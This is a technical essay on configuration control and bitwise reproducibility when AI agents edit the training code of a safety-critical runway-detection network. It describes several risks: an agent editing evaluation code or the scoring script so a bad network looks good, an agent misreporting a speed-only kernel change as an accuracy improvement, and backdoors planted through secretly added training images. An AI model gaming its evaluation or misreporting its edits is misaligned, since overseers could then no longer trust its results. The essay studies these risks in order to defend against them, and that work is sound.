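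A baseline is useful only if it doesn't change and the work that is supposed to start from it actually does. In Wong's comparison of agents with and without a memory of earlier trials, each campaign was supposed to start from the same train.py. The reset failed in a first run of 15 campaigns, so some started from a file that another campaign had modified. The fault was discovered because the harness stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, of the editable files before each trial. Wong then reran all 15 campaigns.

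Autoresearch also changes its own reference point, because each edit it keeps becomes the version that the next one has to beat. This happened up to 15 times in Karpathy's 83 experiments. "Current best" is a better name for that version than "baseline", because nobody has approved it.

Change control normally involves at least two people. NASA requires projects to state who may authorise changes and who may make them at each level of control. Proposing a change also takes a person some effort, which limits the number of trivial proposals. An agent can propose a change every few minutes, and in autoresearch the agent also decides whether to keep each change, using a rule in its instructions that is based on a single score. Under that rule, it would keep an edit that slightly improves the score but breaks the handling of night-time pictures. In Wong's control plane, the agent proposes changes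 and another program decides whether to keep them, but that program also compares only a single score with the current best.

Problem reporting is the part of configuration management that depends most on human temperament. DO-178C calls for recording departures from the plan, defects in the outputs and anomalous behaviour, and for making sure they are resolved. Engineers report a problem because it bothers them or because they expect to have to explain it. An agent will often fix the immediate cause of a crash and carry on. On Wong's version of the autoresearch task, all 120 trials without memory failed. The ledger recorded and classified each failure, but the cause is still undetermined. An engineer would probably have stopped to investigate after the first few. A harness can do something similar by halting after, say, five failures in a row and opening a problem report that only a human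 can close.

### State that version control misses

When the agent discards an edit, Git restores only the files it tracks. Suppose the runway agent upgrades an image library to try a new way of darkening pictures, finds no improvement and resets the branch. The code returns to its earlier state, but the new library stays, and every later run uses it. A discarded edit can affect the final network without appearing anywhere in the network's history.

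| State | How it can change unnoticed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Installed packages | The agent upgrades a library to clear an error | A locked container for every run |
| Data files | The agent corrects labels or pictures in place | Content-addressed, read-only storage |
| Caches | The agent edits the data code, but the run loads pictures that the old code prepared | An empty cache, or cache names that include a hash of the code and inputs |
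| Environment variables | A variable overrides a value in the code | A fixed set of variables, and a log of the settings in effect |
| Remote services | The provider updates the service between two calls | No network access during runs, and stored copies of earlier responses |

Content-addressed storage files each object under the hash of its contents. If the agent changes a single pixel, the picture gets a different hash and therefore a different address, while the old picture stays where it was. For a data set of n files x₁ to xₙ, the developers can compute one fingerprint

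h = H(H(x₁) ‖ H(x₂) ‖ … ‖ H(xₙ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end in a fixed order. The recipe then names h, and anyone can check whether they have the same data by computing it again. Hashing a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, so developers would do it when the data change and not before every short run.

A container image is a packaged file system with all the libraries a program needs. Every trial in *Scientist World* starts from the same pinned image, meaning one fixed at an exact version. Developers can pin an image by using its hash instead of a label such as "latest", which may refer to a different image next week. The GPU driver is normally part of the host machine, not the container, so developers have to record its version separately.

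In Wong's experiments, a fast mode for testing made the training program read the batch size and the number of passes through the data from environment variables and ignore the values in train.py. Agents repeatedly edited those values to no effect, and some got stuck on them, which distorted Wong's comparison between memory settings. The hash of the editable files could not have revealed this, because it would only have shown that the files had changed. The developers need to log the settings that the running program used.

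Trained models are often outside version control too, because they are too large for Git. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, each run overwrites the previous model. To recover an old model, a developer checks out the old commit and reruns the script, which should reproduce the model byte for byte. This works for the small models in that study but may not work for a network trained on GPUs, so the supplier should store the weights of any model it might want to promote.

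A clean-room rebuild can catch what these precautions miss. A fresh machine with no network access receives only the declared recipe and runs it. If the run fails because a file is missing, the recipe was incomplete. If it succeeds but the rebuilt model's behavior differs from the original's by more than the agreed tolerance, something undeclared may have influenced the original. The rebuild requires a full training run, so it makes sense for candidates that might become a baseline but would be wasteful for all 200 edits. NASA similarly recommends audits to confirm that an item matches its recorded version and change history.

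Evaluation code needs stricter protection because a change there can make a bad network look good. In autoresearch, only an instruction stops the agent from editing the evaluation code. Before training starts, Wong's harness enforces a similar rule by rejecting any edit to a protected file. But locking a file gives limited protection if the agent can edit the script that calls it and prints the score, because the agent can change what the script prints. It is better to have the agent send the weights to a separate machine that holds the evaluation code and test images and returns a score.

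The ledger needs the same protection. Wong's control plane only adds records, but the scripts that reran the failed campaigns deleted the old ledgers. Wong disclosed the deletions, and they were not improper. They were possible because the ledger is append-only just for programs that go through the control plane, and any other program with permission to delete the file can still do so.

### The agent as a configuration item

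A developer can rerun the training from the final code, data and settings without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them. Putting the agent itself under configuration management might therefore seem unnecessary.

The agent's configuration has a large effect on what it produces. In Wong's corrected experiment, each campaign gave an agent 15 attempts to improve a classifier for detector signals, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All campaigns started between 0.886 and 0.890. Agents without a memory of earlier attempts reached 0.899 on average, and those with one reached about 0.94. Each setting had only five campaigns, but the gap between the averages is several times the spread among campaigns with the same setting.

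The agent's instructions matter as well. Ding and colleagues call prompts and context "the unlogged variable". Safdar and Saadeldin published a record of their interventions over the ten weeks, most of which changed the agent's brief or its tools. Before the last phase, they added a list of five example directions, and the agent then tried versions of all five. Someone with only the final code would think the agent came up with those ideas.

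Identifying the agent behind every edit is also useful in practice. If the developers discover that one version of the agent tends to mishandle label files, they will want to find everything else it changed.

Developers can version the system prompt, tool definitions and harness like any other files. The agent's memory, however, grows with every trial. If developers save it at the start of a session and log each addition, they can reconstruct its state at any point.

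The language model is the difficult part to preserve. If the supplier runs a model with downloadable weights, it can hash and archive them. If it rents access, it has only the model's name, and Wong warns that a provider may change the model behind a fixed name. The supplier can record the name, the provider's version number if there is one, the date and the full exchange. These records are enough to establish what the agent did, but not to run the same agent again. The supplier should keep them with the agent's work, because it cannot count on having access to the same model later.

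### Whether the agent needs qualification

DO-330 is the aviation standard for qualifying software tools. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy DO-330's objectives where they apply. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, the user group for DO-330 and related standards, explains in *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) that a tool does not need to be qualified if someone independently verifies its output, even if the tool could introduce an error into the software.

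The work needed to qualify a tool depends on its tool qualification level, which runs from TQL-1 (the strictest, with 76 objectives) to TQL-5 (14 objectives). According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), the level depends on how critical the software is and what an error in the tool could do. A tool that could introduce errors into the software falls under criterion 1, while criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that could only fail to detect errors. For level C software such as the runway network, DO-178C assigns TQL-3 to a criterion 1 tool and TQL-5 to the others.

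A development agent that edits the training code falls under criterion 1, and qualifying one at TQL-3 looks infeasible at present. Pothon explains that the tool's requirements have to describe all its functions, so that someone can analyse any that the user did not ask for. Nobody can describe every function of a general-purpose language model. The Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that, for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools used to build the tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, those would include the software that trained it.

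The supplier therefore has to verify the agent's output. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) does this for conventional safety-critical software. A language model drafts the code, and separate tools check it against requirements that engineers wrote. The paper acknowledges that certification would still require configuration management, independence and further evidence about the process.

A trained network is harder to check in this way because no tool can compare its weights with a specification. The nearest equivalent is the full verification that EASA already expects for the frozen network. If the network passes, the tests have also covered the agent's edits to the training code, much as tests of an executable cover the compiler's work. This argument is reasonable for a level C function, but it depends on two conditions.

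The agent must have had no influence over the tests. If it can edit the evaluation code or see the test pictures, the verification is not independent of the tool, and the exemption no longer applies. The supplier also has to consider the agent's other work, because a test of the network does not show that the agent traced each data set back to its source correctly or that its analysis of training stability is sound. EASA asks for both the tracing and the analysis, and a person has to check them separately.

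The supplier might also want a second agent to do the checking. A tool that can miss errors but can't introduce them needs TQL-5 at level C, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software describes as a complete black-box approach that requires no evidence about the tool's development. An AI reviewer would thus be much easier to qualify than an AI author. The supplier would still have to define what the reviewer must detect and test the reviewer in the environment where it will work. If the provider replaced the underlying model, the supplier would have to repeat those tests.

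### Reviewing every edit

The simplest way to manage an agent's changes is to have someone review each one, as they would a junior engineer's. At ten minutes each, the runway agent's 200 weekly edits take about 33 hours to review, most of one engineer's working week. Ten such agents would need eight or nine full-time reviewers.

The timing of review is also a problem because the agent works around the clock. About 19 edits accumulate in the 16 hours between working days, and the reviewer spends the first three hours of the morning on them. If the first edit is wrong, the agent may have built the other 18 on it. The agent could instead wait for approval of each edit, but it would then lose more than three-quarters of the week.

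Much of this effort would go into code that the agent has already discarded. If it keeps edits at the same rate as in Karpathy's chart, about 36 of the 200 survive, and reviewing only those would take six hours instead of 33. Discarded edits can still do damage by changing state outside version control, but a fresh container for each run guards against that more reliably than a reviewer would.

AI reviewers could take over some of the work. Falck and colleagues use one to grade replications. It has ten minutes per attempt, can read the Git history and the full record of the agent's actions, and can rerun the code. They validated its grades against 117 rankings by 20 researchers. Two hundred such reviews also add up to 33 hours, but many can run in parallel. The grades measure replication quality, so they don't establish that an AI reviewer would notice an edit that makes a runway detector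 unsafe.

Reviewing every edit is still sensible where edits are few and have large consequences. Changes to the labelling rules or to how the project splits its data into training and test sets are good candidates.

### Controlling only the promoted baseline

Alternatively, the supplier can let the agent work freely in an isolated workspace and apply change control only when someone proposes to promote the result to a baseline. This fits existing practice quite well. NASA's requirement refers to successive levels of control for each item, and engineers have long tried changes on their own machines before submitting them.

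At the end of the week, the supplier would compare the agent's recipe with the last approved baseline, rebuild the network from the recipe in a clean room, test it independently and have an engineer approve the difference. The engineer would read only the combined change, not each step. This may take less than six hours, because later edits often replace earlier ones.

DO-178C requires suppliers to apply configuration management during development and verification, not only at release, so the workspace must still have automatic versioning and a complete log. The reviewer must also receive the log, because they need to know how many attempts the agent made.

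The combined change may also be hard to understand. Thirty-six edits that each made sense separately can add up to a training script that no engineer would have written, and Barba warns that a decision record is useless to someone who did not do the reasoning. The supplier can limit this problem by promoting changes more often, perhaps once a day, so that each review covers about five kept edits. An engineer who cannot explain an edit can ask the agent to remove it and measure the effect over several training runs.

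### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have developed a third approach. The manufacturer of an AI-enabled device already on the market may need to file a new submission with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get a set of changes approved beforehand.

According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2024), a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) includes the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make any modification the plan describes without a new marketing submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the version of the guidance issued in August 2025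 also covers labelling, quality-system obligations and when a change still needs a submission. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how other agencies can adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

A plan for the runway agent could have the same three parts. It might let the agent darken up to half of the training pictures and change the learning rate by up to a factor of three from the baseline. For validation, the harness would train five networks with different seeds and accept the change if their average miss rate was at most 2.1%. The miss rate's standard deviation across seeds is 0.10 percentage points, so the average of five has a standard error of about 0.045 points. A recipe with a true average of 2.0% would fail this check about once in 80 attempts, and one with a true average of 2.2%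 would pass about as rarely. The impact assessment would set a separate limit for daylight pictures, in case training on darkened pictures makes the network worse on them.

The FDA's approach covers the few changes that a manufacturer expects to make to an approved product, so it cannot be copied directly. Most of an agent's edits happen before approval, when no authority has to consent to each one. At that stage, the plan would be an internal agreement between the supplier's engineers and whoever operates the agent. The plan could save much more work after approval. For instance, a supplier that updates its training framework currently has to revisit EASA's learning objectives. It could propose in advance how it would validate such an update, but EASA would have to agree.

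A plan also needs limits that a program can check. Wong's harness uses two kinds. On some tasks, the agent may edit train.py and no other code, which protects the data and the evaluation but lets the agent change almost anything in the training script. On other tasks, it may change only the listed settings in a configuration file. The second kind is much closer to what the FDA asks for, because someone can assess the effect of changing each setting beforehand.

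Tight limits have drawbacks, though. On one of Wong's tasks, the agent could change only the choice of implementation and the size of the workload. In the main campaign, 24 of 30 trials failed because the agent had used up the permitted options and kept proposing changes that were no longer possible. An agent confined to a short list is much like the older search programs, and a supplier that wants new ideas from it has to let it leave the list sometimes. Edits within the plan could then go through automatically, while an engineer reviews the rest before promotion.

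## Identical weights: bitwise reproduction and GPU nondeterminism

A clean-room rebuild is easiest to judge when the rebuilt network has exactly the same weights as the original, because nobody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Bitwise reproduction requires this exact match, which developers can check by comparing hashes of the two weights files.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, call a computation deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible only if it also gives the same bits on different hardware, such as a CPU and two models of GPU. In AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, by contrast, a run with a fixed seed on fixed hardware counts as reproducible. A supplier who promises "reproducible training" should therefore state which hardware the promise covers, especially since a certification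 authority is unlikely to own the same machines.

### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits and an exponent. Near 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can represent are 8 apart. The computer can't store 100,000,001, so it rounds it back to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

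Both lines add the same three numbers. In exact arithmetic, addition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition isn't associative, because the computer rounds after every step.

Most sums in training are less extreme, and reordering them changes only the last digit or two, but such changes are very common. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Shuffling and adding them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all tiny but mostly not zero. When the runway network learns from a batch of pictures, the gradient for a single weight may be a sum of many thousands of numbers, and the GPU computes such a sum for every weight at every step.

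Rounding is deterministic, so a GPU that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same bits. If a rerun with the same seed gives different weights, something must have changed the order of the additions or the numbers themselves.

### What changes between two runs

GPU programs that carry out individual operations, such as multiplying two matrices, are called kernels. Some kernels use atomic addition, in which each of the GPU's cores adds its contribution to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Two runs on the same GPU can therefore differ even if the developers have held constant everything they can.

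Thinking Machines Lab points out that atomic addition has become rare. Running a language model normally involves none. But training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and some software still uses atomic addition there. Examples include common versions of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, and some of NVIDIA's routines for convolutions, the basic operation of most image networks. The problem could therefore affect the runway network as well.

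Automatic kernel selection is a less obvious source of nondeterminism. For each operation, a GPU library has many kernels that split the sum differently, and an autotuner may time several and keep the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search selected the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Even on a single GPU, repeating the search changed the result for one of the nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast and timings fluctuate. The trained weights can therefore depend on how busy the machine was when training began.

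When several GPUs share a job, each one computes part of a sum and they then combine the parts. The way the work is divided can change the result. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with eight billion weights for 200 steps and changed the number or arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps. With ordinary kernels, the loss matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU for the first 40 steps, then diverged, eventually by up to 4.2%. Runs that stopped and resumed at the same points on one GPU did not diverge, so the new arrangement caused the difference rather than the interruption.

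Many kernels also add numbers in a different order when they process more examples at once. This is the main reason an online language model may answer the same question differently even when it always picks the most probable word. The server batches requests from many users, and the batch size depends on how many people are using it. In training, the batch size is a declared setting, so rerunning with the same settings avoids the problem. But an agent that runs out of GPU memory may process each batch in two halves and add up the gradients. This may change the result on a GPU, even though it usually wouldn't in exact arithmetic.

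The training data can differ too. Training code usually prepares pictures with several worker processes, each with its own random number generator. In PyTorch, a widely used training framework, raising the number of workers from four to eight changes which pictures the code randomly darkens, even with a fixed seed. An agent might make that edit to load data faster. Changing the number of GPUs can also change which examples end up in the same batch. These effects start out much larger than rounding differences because the network learns from different pictures. Donaghy and colleagues avoid them by deriving a single sequence of training text from the seed and dividing it among however many GPUs are available. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that also keeps the batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

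Hardware failures combine several of these problems. A crashed job resumes from its last checkpoint, and it can continue exactly only if that checkpoint includes the weights, the optimiser state, the state of the random generators and the position in the data. If nobody has replaced the broken machine, the job also resumes on fewer GPUs. Restarts are normal even in fairly small jobs. Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on 48 GPUs in 29.5 days, including 1.7 days spent on failures and other engineering problems.

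Some faulty chips occasionally return a wrong number without crashing or reporting an error. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes such silent data corruption in jobs of around 10,000 GPUs, where the errors spread as the machines exchange results. Deterministic software can't prevent this corruption, but it helps detect it, because a rerun on healthy hardware gives different bits from the corrupted run.

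### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs of the same recipe have weights that differ by a tiny amount δₜ after step t. If both then learn from the same batch, the update rule for simple gradient descent gives approximately

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ) δₜ

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. If the loss curves gently upwards, this factor is between −1 and 1 and the difference shrinks. If the loss curves downwards, the factor is greater than 1. If it curves upwards very steeply, so that λ is more than 2/η, each step overshoots and the factor is below −1. The difference grows in both cases, and one such direction is enough.

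For example, a relative difference of 10⁻⁷, about the last digit of a 32-bit number, might grow by 1% per step. It would reach 1% of the weight's size after ln(10⁵)/ln(1.01), or about 1,160 steps. By then the approximation is breaking down, and the two runs are becoming separate networks. The rate varies in real training because the curvature keeps changing. But since the number of steps depends on the logarithm of the starting difference, a difference a thousand times smaller would need only about 700 more steps to reach the same size, so more precise arithmetic only delays the divergence.

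In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen tested sources of randomness one at a time, including the initial weights, the order of the data and the GPU library. For each source, they trained a group of networks and measured how much the networks differed from one another. All the sources had similar effects. Even changing a single bit of the initial weights led to very different final weights. They concluded that the instability of training matters more than the source of the difference.

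In the same year, Zhuang and colleagues studied the randomness that comes from the tools in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*. They trained networks on several types of hardware and compared this randomness with the kind that developers introduce on purpose. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on some parts of the data varied much more. Making training deterministic added overheads of up to 746%, 241% and 196% on three types of GPU.

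More recently, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) confirmed that runs differing only in small details end with meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model may get wrong individual examples that it used to get right. Statistical reproduction addresses how much this affects measured behaviour.

Developers now also train with much shorter number formats, which makes the initial differences larger. Rhyner and colleagues used MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many of its predicted words in MXFP4 as in BF16, a common 16-bit format. When they trained the same model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs with the vendors' standard kernels, the losses differed from the first step. The median difference was about 1%, but it reached 20% at one point. A small image network doesn't need 4-bit arithmetic, so its runs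 would start closer together, though they could still end up just as far apart.

### What deterministic training costs now

In 2022, Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of six open-source models and one commercial model, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026). They recorded the random numbers that the software used and supplied the same ones in the rerun. To control variation from the hardware, they profiled the training program to find operations whose results varied, then patched those operations.

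Bitwise reproduction now works at the largest scale. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model trained on tens of thousands of accelerators with deterministic versions of every computation and communication step. When the developers repeated any training step, the loss matched bit for bit. DeepSeek V4's training system is also deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library with its own because NVIDIA's library selects kernels by undisclosed rules.

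The overhead of bitwise reproduction depends mainly on what developers want to be able to change without changing the weights. Rhyner and colleagues quote NVIDIA's figure for Megatron Core, the company's software for training large models. *DASH* (2026) measured the deterministic mode of existing attention kernels.

| System | What can change without affecting the weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
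| Megatron Core | Nothing; the rerun needs the same arrangement of NVIDIA GPUs | 2% more time |
| Deterministic attention, before the improvements in *DASH* | Nothing | Up to 37.9% lower throughput |
| *CertiSum* | The number and arrangement of GPUs, and the vendor (AMD or NVIDIA) | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with large inputs, up to 77.3% with small ones |
| *OPEN-1B* | The type of processor (NVIDIA or Apple GPU, or an ordinary CPU) | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as standard PyTorch |

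These systems ran different models in different number formats, so the table shows orders of magnitude, not a ranking. The lowest overheads have also fallen recently. *DASH* reschedules the additions so that GPU cores spend less time waiting for each other, which makes the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

Getting the same bits on different hardware is harder, because a fixed order of addition is no longer enough. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. Random numbers also differ, because each platform has its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that imposes one convention everywhere, usually that of the least capable device, and used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can repeat a single step of that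 run on a home computer and check the result, but repeating the whole run that way would take far too long.

This had drawbacks besides the extra time. The library was slower still in 16-bit arithmetic, so they trained with 8-bit numbers, and the resulting loss drifted about 0.2 from that of a standard 16-bit run. They also had to train on roughly a tenth of the text used for a comparable open model.

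*CertiSum* gets rid of the rounding instead of fixing the order. An MXFP4 number is one of a few small values, such as 0.5, 3 or 6, times a power of two. Products of such numbers are whole multiples of a common unit, so a sum of products is a sum of integers aₖbₖ. If

Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then every partial sum fits into the 24 binary digits of a 32-bit number. Nothing needs rounding, and every order of addition gives the same bits. (The sum with 100,000,000 goes wrong because that number is larger than 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.) When Rhyner and colleagues trained on ordinary web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than 24 digits. Their software checks cheaply whether a result is safe and recomputes it exactly if it can't be sure.

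In a comparison of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, the complete training states were identical after 200 steps. Real training runs are far longer, but that should matter little because the method doesn't rely on small errors staying small. The method currently covers only MXFP4, which is a bigger limitation.

The runway supplier can use the slower methods because its network is small and only one run has to be exact. The agent can make its 200 trial runs with fast, ordinary kernels. Once the engineers have chosen a recipe, they retrain the network with reproducible arithmetic and verify the resulting network. If a normal run takes 40 minutes, one that takes 6.8 times as long finishes in about four and a half hours. The final network will differ from the one from the agent's trial run, so the supplier has to test it afresh, which it would have to do anyway.

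### Identical outputs from a finished model

Many of the best-known results on determinism concern inference. Inference is easier to make deterministic than training because it has no backward pass and doesn't change the weights, so these results don't show that training is reproducible.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times, had it always choose the most probable word, and got 80 different answers. With kernels whose order of addition does not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But one task took 61.5% longer with these kernels, 42 seconds instead of 26, according to an OpenAI forum thread titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, has reduced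 the overhead to about 34%.

A developer who controls the whole machine may not need special kernels to get identical outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports tests in which standard software, with no determinism settings, produced bitwise identical outputs as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with integer weights.

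Getting identical results across GPU generations is harder. Much of the GPUs' speed comes from tensor cores, circuits for matrix multiplication whose internal rounding NVIDIA does not document and has changed over time. ReproFuse, a set of kernels by Cooper and colleagues for a model's linear layers (its ordinary matrix multiplications), avoids tensor cores, switches off autotuning, and makes the order of addition depend only on the shape of the matrices. In seven test cases, its outputs were identical on the A100, L40S and H100, three GPUs from different generations. With NVIDIA's own kernels at the same nominal precision, none of the seven gave the same result on all three. ReproFuse doesn't cover attention or training.

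In reinforcement learning, an inference program uses a language model to generate answers, and a training program then adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers were, so any variation in the answers affects the weights. LMSYS combined the inference program SGLang with a training program called slime and reports perfectly reproducible training of a model with eight billion weights. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* addresses a related problem, making the two programs compute exactly the same probabilities for the same text. This made training 2.4 times slower for a model with 1.7 billion weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) achieves the same agreement when the two programs divide the model across different numbers of GPUs.

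The settings that make training bitwise reproducible are easy to lose. vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users to uninstall an attention package, switch on deterministic modes in two programs and set three environment variables, one of which fixes the order in which GPUs combine their results. An agent trying to speed up training might well reinstall the package. Training would then no longer be deterministic, even though the training code would look the same. Anyone who relies on bitwise reproduction therefore has to treat these settings as configuration items.

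### What identical weights prove

Exact rebuilds of conventional software also have a security purpose. Hatta explains that projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, put so much work into them because published source code doesn't protect users if someone has tampered with the computer that compiled it. Users can rule out such tampering only by compiling the code themselves and comparing the results.

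Matching weights also show that the declared recipe is sufficient to produce the network. Suppose someone had secretly added twenty pictures that teach the runway network to ignore any runway with a certain marking. A rerun without those pictures would probably give about the same miss rate on ordinary test pictures, so comparing miss rates would not reveal the manipulation. The weights, however, would almost certainly differ. Donaghy and colleagues consider detecting such backdoors the main benefit of their method, since a few training examples can be enough to plant one.

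Exact comparison also finds inputs that people have overlooked. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model seemed to behave differently on different GPUs. The cause was that the model's standard prompt contained the current date, which nobody had thought of as an input, and some of the tests had run past midnight. In the worst comparison, outputs diverged on about 38% of prompts for this reason alone.

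A match is good evidence only if the rerun is a clean-room rebuild, so that no undeclared file can influence both runs. Developers also have to remove the ordinary causes of nondeterminism before a mismatch can mean anything. Otherwise, every rerun will fail to match, whether or not anyone has hidden anything.

A match also doesn't show that the recipe is good. If the labels put the runway threshold in the wrong place, an exact rerun will reproduce a network that has learned the wrong place. If the twenty poisoned pictures are part of the declared data set, the weights will still match. But after a match, the auditor knows that everything that shaped the network is in the declared material, and can look for problems there.

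Bitwise reproduction does not show that a recipe would work with another seed. If networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds miss 2.0% of the test pictures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, an agent that trains 200 of them and keeps the best will get a miss rate of about 1.73%. Anyone can rerun the recipe with the winning seed and get the same 1.73%, but a network trained with a new seed would still miss about 2.0%. Bitwise reproduction can therefore make a lucky result look more reliable than it is, and runs with other seeds are needed to detect this.

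### When the GPU is no longer made

Aircraft stay in service for decades, much longer than GPUs. NVIDIA's V100 was a leading training GPU when it appeared in 2017, but version 13 of CUDA, the company's GPU software, dropped support for it in 2025. Suppose that in 2036, ten years after the runway network entered service, an incident leads the authority to ask whether the installed weights came from the declared recipe. The supplier still has the data, the code and the container image, but the GPU used for training is no longer sold.

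The aircraft isn't affected, because its flight computer runs a frozen network, and the supplier still has the weights file. But the supplier can no longer answer the authority's question by rerunning the recipe. Modern GPUs may round differently even if the old software still runs on them.

The supplier could have stored a few of the original machines. This is cheap for a network that trains on one GPU, but the machines have to work after ten years in storage, with a driver and operating system that no longer receive security updates. Starting them up once a year and repeating a short training run would be sensible.

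Emulation may also be possible. Cooper and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a system that reproduces the undocumented arithmetic of three generations of NVIDIA tensor cores on a CPU. It runs about an order of magnitude slower, which could still be acceptable for a small network. But someone has to work out how a chip rounds while working chips still exist, and a supplier can't count on anyone having done so for its particular GPU.

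A safer approach is to train the final network with hardware-independent arithmetic, as Donaghy and colleagues did. The supplier should then be able to repeat the run on whatever processors exist in 2036, but it must preserve the arithmetic library as carefully as the data. The library Donaghy and colleagues used is proprietary, so another company would need a licence that lets it keep and adapt the source code. Somebody would also have to port the library to the new processors and check that every operation still gives the same bits.

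If the supplier did none of this, it can still retrain the network on new hardware and compare how the two networks behave. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*. They took a published language model that its developers had trained on GPUs, retrained it from scratch on Google's own chips with different software, and matched the original on held-out test measures. Such a match supports the claim that the recipe produces networks of this kind, but it can't rule out the twenty secret pictures.

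For most suppliers, the best time for the exact rerun is before approval, when the hardware is still easy to buy. An independent party can do the rerun, compare the hashes and sign a report. That report remains valid evidence of the weights' origin even when the GPUs no longer work. Requiring suppliers to keep the ability to repeat the run throughout the aircraft's life would cost them much more, and would add little if the first rerun was properly independent.

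### When the agent rewrites a kernel

Suppose the runway agent finds that one layer of the network takes a fifth of the training time. It writes a new kernel that is three times as fast and commits it with the message "faster, same result". It has checked that the two kernels' outputs agree to within one part in 100,000 on some test inputs. The agent has not mentioned, and may not have noticed, that the new kernel adds the numbers in a different order.

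The old network is still reproducible as long as the old kernel is in the version history, and the new order of addition is as correct as the old one. But the next training run will produce different weights, and its miss rate may be 1.9% instead of 2.0% by chance. The agent might then record a change made only for speed as an improvement in accuracy.

More seriously, a harmless change in rounding and a real bug can look alike. Rhyner and colleagues warn that tests with a tolerance may accept many incorrect kernels. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpGuard* that no single tolerance works, because a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in a network's raw outputs but indicate a serious error in the loss.

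One example comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. More than 3,000 steps into a training run on a thousand GPUs, an alert warned of unusual gradients. Experienced developers spent five days repeating experiments without finding the cause, which was a kernel in which two operations could interfere with each other. This happened only with rare inputs and corrupted a few rows of numbers. At the first faulty step, the loss changed by only about 0.00001.

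OpGuard finds such faults by comparing a suspect run with a reference run, bit for bit. It computes a short fingerprint of the numbers at many points in each step and reports the first point where the two runs differ. ByteDance has used it to diagnose more than twenty problems, and the time needed fell from days to minutes. Zhou and colleagues could often match runs whose code was several commits apart, provided both versions performed the same computation.

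The runway supplier can use the same idea to check the agent's edits. Whenever the agent claims that an edit affects only speed, the harness loads a saved checkpoint, runs one training step with the old code and one with the new, and compares every bit, which takes seconds. If the bits match, the claim is probably true. If they don't, the agent has to restore the old order of addition or declare a change to the recipe. If it declares a change, the supplier trains several networks to find out what the change does. Neither the agent nor the reviewer has to decide whether a small difference is harmless.

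Testing one step can miss a fault that occurs only with unusual inputs, like the one at ByteDance, so the test should include such inputs, for example a smaller batch than usual or pictures without a runway. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* also proposes static verification, analysing a kernel's bitwise behaviour without running it on every input.

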